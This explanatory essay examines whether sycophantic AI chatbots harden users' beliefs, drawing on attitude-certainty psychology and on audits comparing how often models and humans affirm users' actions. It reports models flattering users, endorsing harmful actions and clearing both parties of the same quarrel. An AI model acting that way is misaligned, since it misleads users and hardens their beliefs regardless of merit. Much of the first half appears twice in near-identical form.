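# Does validation from AI chatbots harden beliefs, and how long does it last?

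## What does it mean for a belief to harden, and how do chatbots validate people?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini converse in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, but also ask them whether they were right to shout at a sister, whether to quit a job or whether a tax is fair. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found that nearly a third of US teenagers talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice.

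In these conversations, the chatbot tends to take the user's side. Validation means telling a person that their view, feeling or action is right or reasonable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users more than the merits warrant. Researchers ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 to test how this affects people, and several have conflicting results. Part of the difficulty is that "it made them believe it more" can describe quite different changes, which psychologists who study attitudes had distinguished long before chatbots existed.

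### Attitudes, and how sure people are of them

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a policy, a person or an action. It has a direction (for or against) and an extremity, which Tormala and Rucker (2025) define in *Attitudes* as its distance from neutral. For example, if a survey asks about gun control on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), the neutral point is 4, so an answer of 6 is favourable and fairly extreme.

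Suppose two people both answer 6. One has followed the issue for years and has no doubt about their answer. The other picked 6 because it seemed about right, and would not be very surprised to be wrong. Their attitudes match in direction and extremity, but the two people differ in attitude certainty, which is how convinced a person is that their attitude is right and truly their own.

Certainty is a judgment about one's own attitude, and it can change when the attitude doesn't. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes an experiment by the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty in which participants argued against a persuasive message. Everyone had the same text, but some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. Nobody's attitude moved toward the message, but the people who thought they had resisted strong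 arguments became more certain of their original view. A survey that measured only attitudes would have missed this effect.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. If the unsure person spends ten minutes with a chatbot that agrees with them about gun control, they may go from 6 to 7, which is a more extreme attitude. Or they may answer 6 again but now be sure of it. Someone who starts at 7 can't move any higher on the scale but can still become more certain.

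Certainty and extremity often go together. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, reproduce an analysis of attitudes to capital punishment and abortion in which certainty clustered with extremity, while the importance people attached to the issue clustered with how much they knew about it. If a study finds higher certainty after a chat, researchers therefore also need to measure extremity to tell whether people became surer of the same view or moved to a more extreme one.

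Being certain of an attitude is also different from considering the issue important. In another study that Eaton and colleagues review, people who were certain of their policy attitude were less willing to accept any candidate other than their favourite, and how important the issue was to them made no difference. Only importance predicted who voted. If chatbots raise only certainty, they might make people less tolerant of the other side without making them more likely to vote.

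Certainty has two parts, clarity and correctness. Clarity is knowing what one's own attitude is, and correctness is feeling that it is the right one to hold. Researchers measure clarity by asking people how certain they are that they know their true attitude toward, say, a tax on junk food, and correctness by asking how certain they are that theirs is "the correct attitude to have". Answers typically run from 1 (not at all certain) to 9 (extremely certain). Someone can be high on one and low on the other, such as a person who is sure they favour the tax but unsure whether they should.

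The distinction matters for chatbots because a single conversation can raise both clarity and correctness. Repeating an opinion tends to raise clarity, and hearing that others share it tends to raise correctness. A user who explains a grievance over eight messages and gets agreement each time has done both, so if they end up more certain, the chatbot's agreement may be only part of the cause.

Certainty is also hard to measure. Researchers can test knowledge with a quiz, but *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* notes that no objective measure of certainty exists. People have to report their own. Someone who has just been told they are right may give a higher rating partly because the validation is so recent, so a rating taken at the end of the chat is weak evidence of a lasting change.

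### When certainty counts as hardening

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts and affects what the person thinks and does. Lasting includes both persistence and resistance. Persistence is how much an attitude, or the person's certainty about it, stays the same over time when nobody challenges it. Resistance is how little an attitude changes when the person encounters a counterargument.

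An attitude can persist for a long time without being resistant to counterarguments. The standard example is the psychologist William McGuire's work on cultural truisms, which Tormala and Rucker summarise. People very strongly endorsed beliefs they had presumably held since childhood, such as the value of brushing one's teeth every day. When McGuire presented arguments against these beliefs, they gave way easily because people had never had to defend them. Resistance without persistence also seems possible. A person fresh from a heated debate may reject every objection that evening but have drifted back to indifference a month later.

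This gives some reason to worry about beliefs that people form with an agreeable chatbot. Such a belief has had a lot of approval and perhaps no opposition, so it is in roughly the same position as a truism. The theory is consistent with two outcomes. The belief might last for years in a person who never hears the other side, then collapse at the first good objection. Or the approval might make the person so sure that they dismiss the objection.

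Certainty usually predicts durability. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that people who were more certain of their attitude toward a political candidate were more likely to hold a similar attitude ten or more days later, and that people who were more certain about a new exam policy were better at resisting attempts to change their minds. But certainty doesn't guarantee that a belief will last, especially when it comes from a single pleasant conversation. Tormala and Rucker treat certainty as a predictor of strength, not as strength itself. Extremity is no more reliable as a sign of strength. They describe a study in which people who made a difficult choice between two options came to hold extremely favourable attitudes toward the one they picked, but those attitudes were often easier to shake with even slight negative feedback.

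Eaton and colleagues argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for separate outcomes with different causes. If they are right, showing that an attitude persists over time does not show that it resists persuasion, and researchers have to test each directly.

Hardening therefore means a rise in certainty that also persists or makes the attitude more resistant. To show persistence, researchers have to ask people again after days or weeks. To show resistance, they have to present a counterargument and compare how far people move with and without chatbot validation. Without either follow-up, higher certainty at the end of a chat may be the start of hardening or may fade within hours.

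### What a chatbot does when it validates someone

Validation is sometimes appropriate. A person who asks whether it was reasonable to leave a job where the boss screamed at them should probably be told yes. The same answer is sycophantic when the facts do not support it. It is often impossible to tell from a single reply whether the validation is warranted, because most personal questions have no established correct answer.

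Early research avoided this problem by testing whether models agree with claims. For example, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and the model either corrects the mistake or agrees. Cheng and colleagues argue that this misses most of what happens in advice conversations, where a model can reject the user's claim and still validate the user. In their example, a person writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you."

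That reply affirms an action. In another case, a visitor to a park with no bins hung bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was "commendable". A chatbot can also praise the person. One user described growing close to a younger colleague whose girlfriend was pregnant, and Claude answered that the user's decision to create some distance "shows your integrity". The least obvious form of validation is accepting the user's framing. If someone writes "I think my partner doesn't care about me" and the chatbot goes straight to tips for coping with an uncaring partner, its reply implicitly accepts the premise.

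Chatbots differ from human advice-givers more in how often they reassure people than in how often they accept their framing. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these behaviours, compared 11 models with humans on 3,027 open-ended questions. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for humans. They left the user's framing unchallenged in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for humans.

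The tendency probably comes in part from training on human approval. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and adjust the model to produce more replies like it. If people even slightly prefer replies that side with them, this training makes such replies more common, even if nobody asks for flattery. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to 1,445 advice questions in preference data and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, against 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also less direct. A sample of 10,000 pairs from another training dataset showed the same two differences. These differences are small, but training reinforces them over a great many examples. The preferred and rejected replies accepted the user's framing equally often, so approval does not obviously explain that habit. The differences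 in the data don't prove that preference training caused the behaviour, but they are consistent with experiments Cheng and colleagues ran on people, in which participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality.

### How often models affirm users, compared with people

The most widely quoted figure on chatbot sycophancy is that models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans". It comes from an audit in which Cheng and colleagues put 11,587 prompts to 11 models: 3,027 advice questions, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful actions such as forging a signature. For the advice questions and the harmful statements, another model classified each reply as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly declining to endorse it, endorsing it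 only by implication, or neutral. The endorsement rate is the share of explicit replies that endorsed the action.

The 49% is in percentage points, not a relative increase. In an earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the human rate on the advice questions was 39.1%. The models ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%. The 49% is probably the average of that 48-point gap and two plain endorsement rates, 51% on the forum posts and 47% on the harmful statements.

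So the usual phrasing understates the gap. But the size of the gap also depends on a choice about which replies to count. The endorsement rate leaves out every reply that was neutral or endorsed the action only by implication, and these made up 57 to 86% of the models' replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human ones. Cheng and colleagues excluded them because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. With those replies back in the total, their counts give a different picture:

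| Replies to the advice questions | Humans | Average of 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorse, as a share of explicit replies | 39% | 87% |
| Endorse, as a share of all replies | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly decline to endorse, as a share of all replies | 19% | 3% |

The models still endorse about twice as often as people, but the gap in the second row is 13 points instead of 48, and two of the models (Qwen and Mistral-7B) endorse at roughly the human rate. In the last row, nearly one in five human answers told the person, in effect, that they should not have done it or should not do it, compared with about one in thirty model answers. Much of what the audit measured as extra agreement is models objecting less often than people do.

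On the Reddit posts, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts on which the community had ruled against the writer. The models endorsed the harmful statements 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, but there was no human comparison for these statements.

Reddit is also an odd basis for comparison, because most of the human advice consisted of highly rated comments by strangers, who have no friendship to protect and may be blunter than a friend would be. The result on the forum posts held up when Cheng and colleagues used judgments from paid online workers instead. I think a test that doesn't compare chatbots with people would address this worry better, and *ELEPHANT* contains one.

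## What does it mean for a belief to harden, and how do chatbots validate people?

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up facts, but also to ask whether they were right to shout at a sister, whether to quit a job, or whether a tax is fair. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice.

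In these conversations the chatbot tends to take the user's side. Validation means telling a person that their view, feeling or action is right or reasonable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its users more than the merits warrant. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested how this affects people, and several produced conflicting results. The effects are hard to pin down partly because "it made them believe it more" can describe quite different changes, which psychologists who study attitudes had distinguished long before chatbots existed.

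### Attitudes, and how sure people are of them

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a policy, a person or an action. It has a direction (for or against) and an extremity, which Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define as the attitude's distance from neutral. On a gun control survey with a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), neutral is 4, so an answer of 6 is favourable and fairly extreme.

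Two people who both answer 6 have attitudes that match in direction and extremity, but they can differ in attitude certainty, which is how convinced a person is that their own attitude is right and truly theirs. One might have followed the issue for years and have no doubt about the answer. The other might have picked 6 because it seemed about right, and would not be very surprised to be wrong.

Certainty is a person's judgment about their own attitude, and it can change while the attitude stays the same. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes an experiment by the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty that showed this. Participants argued against a persuasive message. They all had the same text, but some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. Nobody's attitude moved toward the message, so a survey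 that measured only attitudes would have found no effect. However, the people who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original view.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. If the unsure person spends ten minutes with a chatbot that agrees with them about gun control, they may go from 6 to 7, which is a more extreme attitude, or they may answer 6 again but now be sure of it. Someone who starts at 7 can't go any higher on the scale but can still become more certain.

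Certainty and extremity often go together. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, reproduce an analysis of attitudes to capital punishment and abortion in which certainty clustered with extremity, and the importance people attached to the issue clustered with how much they knew about it. Researchers who find higher certainty after a chat therefore also need to measure extremity to tell whether people became surer of the same view or moved to a more extreme one.

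Being certain of a view is also different from caring about the issue. In another study that Eaton and colleagues review, people who were more certain of their policy attitude were less willing to accept any candidate other than their favourite, however important the issue was to them. Only importance predicted whether they voted. If chatbots raise only certainty, they might make people less tolerant of the other side without making them more likely to vote.

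Certainty has two parts, clarity and correctness. Clarity is knowing what one's own attitude is, and researchers measure it by asking how certain people are that they know their true attitude toward, say, a tax on junk food. Correctness is feeling that one's attitude is the right one to hold, and they measure it by asking how certain people are that theirs is "the correct attitude to have". Answers typically run from 1 (not at all certain) to 9 (extremely certain). A person can score high on one and low on the other, for example by being sure they favour the tax but unsure whether they should.

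A conversation with a chatbot can raise both clarity and correctness at once. Stating an opinion several times tends to raise clarity, and hearing that others share it tends to raise correctness. A user who explains a grievance over eight messages and gets agreement each time does both. If the user ends up more certain, the chatbot's agreement may have caused only part of the increase.

Researchers can test knowledge with a quiz, but *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* points out that no objective measure of certainty exists. Researchers have to ask people how certain they are. Someone who has just been told they are right may give a higher rating partly because the compliment is still fresh, so a rating taken at the end of the chat is weak evidence of a lasting change.

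### When certainty counts as hardening

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts and affects what the person thinks and does. Lasting involves both persistence and resistance. Persistence is how much an attitude, or the person's certainty about it, stays the same over time when nobody challenges it. Resistance is how little the attitude changes when someone argues against it.

An attitude can be persistent without being resistant to challenge. The standard example comes from the psychologist William McGuire's work on cultural truisms, which Tormala and Rucker summarise. People very strongly endorsed beliefs such as the value of brushing one's teeth every day, which they had presumably held since childhood. These beliefs gave way easily to opposing arguments because nobody had ever had to defend them. The reverse also seems possible. Someone fresh from a heated debate may reject every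 objection that evening and be indifferent again a month later.

A belief that someone forms with an agreeable chatbot is roughly like a truism, because it has had a lot of approval and perhaps no opposition. The theory allows two outcomes. The belief might last for years while the person never hears the other side and then collapse at the first good objection, or the approval might leave the person so sure that they dismiss the objection.

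Certainty usually predicts durability. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes studies in which people who were more certain of their attitude toward a political candidate were more likely to have a similar attitude ten or more days later, and people who were more certain about a new exam policy were more likely to resist an attempt to change their minds. But certainty doesn't guarantee that a belief will last, especially when it comes from a single pleasant conversation. Tormala and Rucker treat certainty as a predictor of strength, not as strength itself. Extremity isn't a more reliable sign of strength. They describe a study in which a difficult choice between two options left people with extremely favourable attitudes to the one they picked, yet even slight negative feedback could often shake those attitudes.

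Eaton and colleagues go further and argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for separate outcomes with different causes. If they are right, showing that an attitude persists over time does not show that it resists change, and researchers have to test each directly.

A belief hardens when a person becomes more certain of it and that certainty lasts or makes the belief more resistant to change. To test whether the certainty lasts, researchers have to ask people again after days or weeks. They can test resistance by presenting a counterargument and measuring how far people move compared with those whom no chatbot had validated. Without either test, a rise in certainty at the end of a chat may be the start of hardening or may fade within hours.

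### What a chatbot does when it validates someone

Validation is sometimes appropriate. A person who asks whether it was reasonable to leave a job where the boss screamed at them should probably be told yes. The same answer is sycophantic when the facts don't support it, but it is often impossible to tell from a single reply whether they do, because most personal questions have no agreed correct answer.

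Early research avoided this problem by testing whether models agree with users' claims, such as the false claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues argue that this misses the more consequential kinds of affirmation, because a model can reject a user's claim and still validate the user. In their example, a person writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you."

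A chatbot can validate someone by affirming an action. When a visitor to a park with no bins hung bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether this was wrong, GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was "commendable". A chatbot can also praise the person. One user described growing close to a younger colleague whose girlfriend was pregnant, and Claude answered that the user's decision to create some distance "shows your integrity". The least obvious form of validation is accepting the user's framing. If someone writes "I think my partner doesn't care about me" and the chatbot goes straight to tips for coping with an uncaring partner, it has accepted the premise without stating it.

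Some of these forms are more common than others. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, compared 11 models with human advice-givers on 3,027 open-ended questions. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans. They left the user's framing unchallenged in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for the humans. The models therefore differed from the humans more in how often they offered open reassurance than in how often they accepted the user's premises.

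Chatbots probably validate people partly because they are trained on human approval. After a model has learned to produce text, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. If people even slightly prefer replies that side with them, the model learns to side with them. Cheng and colleagues looked for this preference in the training data. In pairs of replies to 1,445 advice questions, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and the preferred replies were also less direct. A sample of 10,000 pairs from another training dataset showed the same two differences. These differences are small, but training reinforces them over many examples. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ in how often they accepted the user's framing, so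 approval does not obviously explain that habit. The data also does not prove that people's preferences caused the models to validate users. But that explanation fits the experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran on people, in which participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality.

### How often models affirm users, compared with people

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans", based on an audit that put 11,587 prompts to 11 models. The prompts were 3,027 advice questions, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature. For the advice questions and harmful statements, a language model classified each reply as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly declining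 to endorse it, endorsing it only by implication, or neutral. The endorsement rate is the share of replies in the first two categories that endorsed the action.

The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. An earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, has the counts. On the advice questions, the human rate was 39.1%, while the models ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%. The models' average was 48 points higher than the human rate and more than twice as large. A relative increase of 49% would have put it at only 58%. The 49% is probably the average of that 48-point gap and two plain endorsement rates, 51% on the forum posts and 47% on the harmful statements.

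So the usual phrasing understates the gap. But the size of the gap also depends on which replies one counts. The endorsement rate leaves out every reply that was neutral or endorsed the action only by implication, and these made up 57 to 86% of the models' replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human ones. Cheng and colleagues excluded them because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. With those replies back in the total, the same counts give a different picture:

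| Replies to the advice questions | Humans | Average of 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorse, as a share of explicit replies | 39% | 87% |
| Endorse, as a share of all replies | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly decline to endorse, as a share of all replies | 19% | 3% |

The models still endorse about twice as often as people, but the gap in the second row is 13 points instead of 48, and two of the models (Qwen and Mistral-7B) are roughly at the human level. The last row shows that nearly one in five human answers openly refused to back what the person had done or planned to do, compared with about one in thirty model answers. Much of what the audit measured as extra agreement came from the models disagreeing less often.

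On the Reddit posts, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The models endorsed the harmful statements 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. There was no human comparison for these statements.

Reddit is also an unusual standard for comparison, because most of the human advice came from highly rated comments by strangers, who have no friendship to protect and may be blunter than a friend. The result on the forum posts held up when Cheng and colleagues used judgments from online crowdworkers instead, but a test that doesn't depend on human judgments for comparison is more convincing. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit conflicts in which the community had sided with the writer, had GPT-4o retell each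 one from the other party's point of view, and gave the models both versions. A model with a consistent standard, lenient or strict, should not clear both parties of the same quarrel. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of cases. Claude and Gemini did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and one of the Llama models in 68%, so the amount of validation a person gets depends a great deal on which chatbot they use. All these tests date from March to September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

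The replies that the audit set aside also matter for experiments on people. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot in their own experiments, partly because "neutral" replies often came across as implicit approval. A chatbot that takes no side may still make users feel validated, so it is an awkward baseline for measuring the effects of validation.

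## Why does agreement from others make people more certain, and does a chatbot count as "others"?

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to find out whether their opinions are correct. According to *Social Comparison Processes*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Festinger thought that people look for an objective test first and, if they can't find one, are likely to compare themselves with others. A runner can time herself, but someone who wonders whether his poems are good has no such test, so his opinion of them depends largely on what other people think.

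Measurement can't settle most of the personal and political questions that people bring to chatbots, such as whether a tax is fair or whether someone was right to shout at a sister. If Festinger was right, other people's agreement is some of the best evidence available on such questions, so it should make people more certain. Experiments mostly support this when the agreement comes from people. It is less clear whether a chatbot's agreement has the same effect, because that depends on what people take the chatbot to be.

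### Agreement raises correctness, repetition raises clarity

*Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) reports four experiments on the two parts of certainty. In one, described in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy, and the researchers then told them that either a majority or a minority of students agreed with them. Those told they were in the majority felt more certain, although they had learned only how many students agreed, which is not an argument for or against the policy.

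The increase was in correctness, and hearing about the majority did not affect clarity. Stating an attitude repeatedly did the reverse.

Researchers can therefore begin to separate the effect of a chatbot's agreement from that of typing out an opinion several times if they measure both how clear people are about their opinion after a chat and how sure they are that it is correct. Being heard can also raise clarity. In experiments on listening, people who talked to an attentive, non-judgmental listener became clearer about their attitudes, but no surer that those attitudes were correct once the researchers separated the two statistically. A rise in people's certainty that they are correct points more toward agreement. It may also matter more for arguments with other people, since *When I'm right you're wrong* (Niedbala, Hohman and Elleby, 2018) links this kind of certainty to anger at opponents.

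The review *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* proposes that people judge their own attitudes partly by judging, not always deliberately, whether the information behind them is accurate, complete, relevant, legitimate to use and important. They also notice whether the attitude feels right. Agreement from others mainly affects the first of these judgments, or "appraisals", which is accuracy. A student who learns that other students looked at the same policy and came to the same conclusion can infer that the facts behind it are probably sound, especially if the others reached it in the same way.

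It is reasonable to become more certain when other people agree, if they made up their own minds. Their agreement is much weaker evidence when they have heard only one account, as a chatbot usually has. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister and gets agreement has learned that their version sounds convincing, but they still have no second observer to confirm what happened.

A chatbot's reply can also affect several appraisals at once. A long answer that lists reasons may make the user's information seem more complete, and a warm one may make the attitude feel right. The review fits existing experiments into this scheme after the fact. According to the review, researchers have rarely measured the appraisals behind a given effect, so perceived accuracy is a plausible but unestablished explanation of why consensus makes people more certain.

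### When certainty and consensus go together for other reasons

Outside the laboratory, people's greater confidence in popular opinions is poor evidence that popularity made them confident. Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, found the same link without any social pressure on participants, and their explanation doesn't depend on what others think.

In their model, a person asked about capital punishment draws a handful of considerations from memory, each for or against, and goes with the majority rather than looking up a stored answer. Their certainty depends on how consistently the considerations point the same way. Suppose that 90% of the considerations people could draw on favour one side, and that each person draws five at random. All five will point the same way about 59% of the time, and 99% of people will end up on the favoured side. If only 60%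 of the considerations favour that side, all five will agree about 9% of the time, and only 68% of people will end up there. People therefore agree more and are more certain on the first issue, even if they haven't consulted each other.

This matters for surveys that find heavy chatbot users more certain of their opinions, but not for the experiment on the university policy, where the researchers decided who heard about a majority. It also suggests that a chatbot could make people more certain just by giving them reasons that all support one side.

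An experiment by Visser and Mirabile (2004), which Prislin, Shaffer and Crowder (2012) summarise in *Populism vs. Elitism*, provides stronger evidence for a social effect. Some participants were in a network where everyone supported their attitude, and others were in one with a range of views where only a few people did. Those in the like-minded network became more certain and resisted persuasion better.

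Depending on who agrees, agreement can fail to make people more certain, or even make them less certain. In two experiments, Clarkson, Tormala and colleagues (2013, *The malleable influence of social consensus on attitude certainty*) found that people who wanted to belong to a group became more certain when the group shared their attitude, while people who wanted to stand apart from it became more certain when few of its members did. Someone who prides themselves on seeing through conventional opinion may therefore gain little certainty from hearing that everyone agrees. A chatbot could still validate them by telling them that they have noticed something most people miss.

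### Agreement that people only assume

People can believe others agree with them without hearing from anyone. They tend to overestimate how many share their view, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977) and tested it with a sandwich board.

Researchers asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a large sign. The students thought they had come for a study of communication techniques. The sign read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. They could refuse and still get their course credit. After choosing privately, they estimated how many of their peers would agree to wear the sign.

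| Sign | Students who agreed to wear it | Wearers' estimate | Refusers' estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

Both groups thought that most people would do what they had done. The wearers happened to be about right overall, and for "Eat at Joe's" they underestimated how many students would join them. The refusers thought that 67% would refuse, but only 40% did. For this reason, Ross and colleagues define the effect by comparing the two groups' estimates, not by checking whether each person guessed too high.

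Some of this gap is reasonable. Someone who has just refused to wear a sign has learned that at least one student finds it embarrassing, and if they know nothing else about their peers, they have reason to raise their estimate of how many would refuse. But everyone in the study was estimating the same number, and the groups' estimates were 29 points apart.

In another of their studies, 80 students answered questions about themselves and then guessed how other students would answer, or did the two tasks in reverse order. The effect was strong for expectations about politics, but there was no reliable effect for everyday activities such as playing tennis. Students who thought a woman would join the US Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of students expected the same, while those who doubted it estimated 35%. Expectations about politics are also the kind of opinion that people take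 to chatbots.

Assumed agreement can make people more certain, much as real agreement does. Prislin and colleagues cite work by Rolf Holtz, who found that people become more certain of an attitude when they project it onto others. A person can therefore assume that most people share their view because they hold it themselves, then feel reassured by that imagined majority.

A friend might make someone less certain of a belief by mentioning that nobody else the friend knows shares it, but an agreeable chatbot probably won't. In that case the chatbot would preserve certainty that a conversation with a person would have reduced. An experiment that compared chatbot users only with people who talked to nobody would miss this effect, so it would need a third group who talked to another person.

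### Can one source do the work of a majority?

A chatbot is a single source, and the experiments above are about what many people think. But Prislin and colleagues found that something else can substitute for consensus. Each of their 130 undergraduate participants discussed the legalisation of marijuana with five people who were secretly working for the researchers. The participant always spoke first. Then either three of the five agreed with the participant and two disagreed, or one agreed and four disagreed.

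After the discussion, the experimenter gave high status to one side, either the participant and their supporters or their opponents. The experimenter looked at that side and said that researchers were especially interested in them because their way of thinking was typical of future leaders. That side was invited to talk to a lead researcher, and the experimenter dismissed the others. The participants then rated how correct they felt their opinion was, from 1 to 5.

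| Status of the participant's side | Most of the group disagreed | Most of the group agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2.81 | 3.44 |
| High | 3.53 | 3.63 |

Only participants whose side had neither high status nor a majority scored clearly lower on correctness. Being in the majority raised correctness by 0.80 standard deviations for people whose side had low status, and high status raised it by 0.99 for people in the minority, both large effects. Having both did not reliably raise correctness more than having one. High status also made people a little clearer about what they thought (4.32 compared with 4.03). The number of supporters did not significantly affect clarity, as in the experiments by Petrocelli and colleagues.

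The experiment gave status to the participant's own position. It didn't test whether agreement from a high-status person makes people as certain as agreement from a majority, so it doesn't quite show that a prestigious chatbot can substitute for a majority. Still, the status came from one authoritative person who praised how the participant thought, and chatbots do something similar when they tell users that a decision "shows your integrity". The experimenter's praise was more credible because it came with an invitation and the opponents were sent home, whereas a chatbot gives compliments freely and could give the user's opponent the same one.

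The reported attitudes were measured before the discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether status also made them more extreme.

### A peer, an expert or the voice of the public

Users might see an agreeing chatbot as another peer, an expert, or a proxy for what most people think. Research on consensus and status suggests that these perceptions would have different effects.

| How the user sees the chatbot | Expected effect on correctness | Expected effect on the user's estimate of how many people agree | What should weaken the effect |
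| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A peer | Small rise | Small rise at most | Learning that it agrees with everyone |
| An expert | Larger rise, even for views the user knows to be unpopular | None | Evidence that it is biased or makes mistakes |
| A proxy for the public | Rise that depends on the change in the estimate | Clear rise | Seeing a real opinion poll |

One reason to think a chatbot counts as a peer is how people describe chatbots that agree with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants often called chatbots that reinforced their opinion friendly and kind, but they were more likely to credit chatbots that opposed them with strong reasoning. Agreement may make a chatbot more likeable but less authoritative.

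People also respond to the number of AI speakers. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants discussed an issue with either one AI agent or several that presented the same content. The group of agents created more pressure to go along with the majority, which suggests that people don't treat a single agent as a crowd. A user who asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question and gets three endorsements might feel that a majority agrees with them, although the three models share similar training and a similar tendency to agree.

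Yet people are more likely to ask a chatbot than a peer to make a judgment for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. The researchers counted "oracle" messages, which asked the partner to supply a judgment, decision or interpretation instead of helping the person reach their own. These made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Most of the difference came from people asking to be told what to do. The "human" was a language model playing a person, so differences in how the two partners wrote may explain some of the gap.

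In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated a helpful AI adviser as more reliable than a helpful human one (5.4 compared with 4.3 out of 7) and more persuasive (6.0 compared with 4.5). When the advisers were only sometimes helpful, the AI's reliability rating fell to 4.0, only slightly above the human's 3.8, but people still found the AI more persuasive (5.3 compared with 4.4).

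Other results count against the idea that people see chatbots as experts. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people trusted comments more when they were labelled as written by a human than when they were labelled as written by an AI. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Respondents trusted chatbots less than experts on all six topics, and less than friends and family on every topic except climate change, but more than newspapers, television and social media. About 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, but only 38% did on personal relationships. The sample came from an online research platform, whose members probably use chatbots more than most people do.

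These findings may differ because they compare chatbots with different kinds of people. The survey asked about professionals and friends, while the supposed human in the oracle experiment was an anonymous stranger. People may well rank a chatbot above a stranger and below a doctor. *Label Over Logic?* doesn't fit this explanation, because the people who wrote its comments were presumably strangers too. Perhaps people want opinions in a public debate to come from humans, but care less about this when they want advice. No experiment seems to have compared the two situations directly.

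Whether a chatbot looks impartial seems to matter more than its expertise. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the chatbot as objective, and people often described the flattering versions as fair and honest. Another PsyPost article, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, describes political experiments in which participants tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. Doubts about impartiality reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who got the stronger of two treatments meant to make the chatbot seem politically biased were 0.31 standard deviations less likely to call it persuasive.

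If a chatbot looks unbiased to users because it agrees with them, they have no reason to discount its agreement the way they should discount a known flatterer's.

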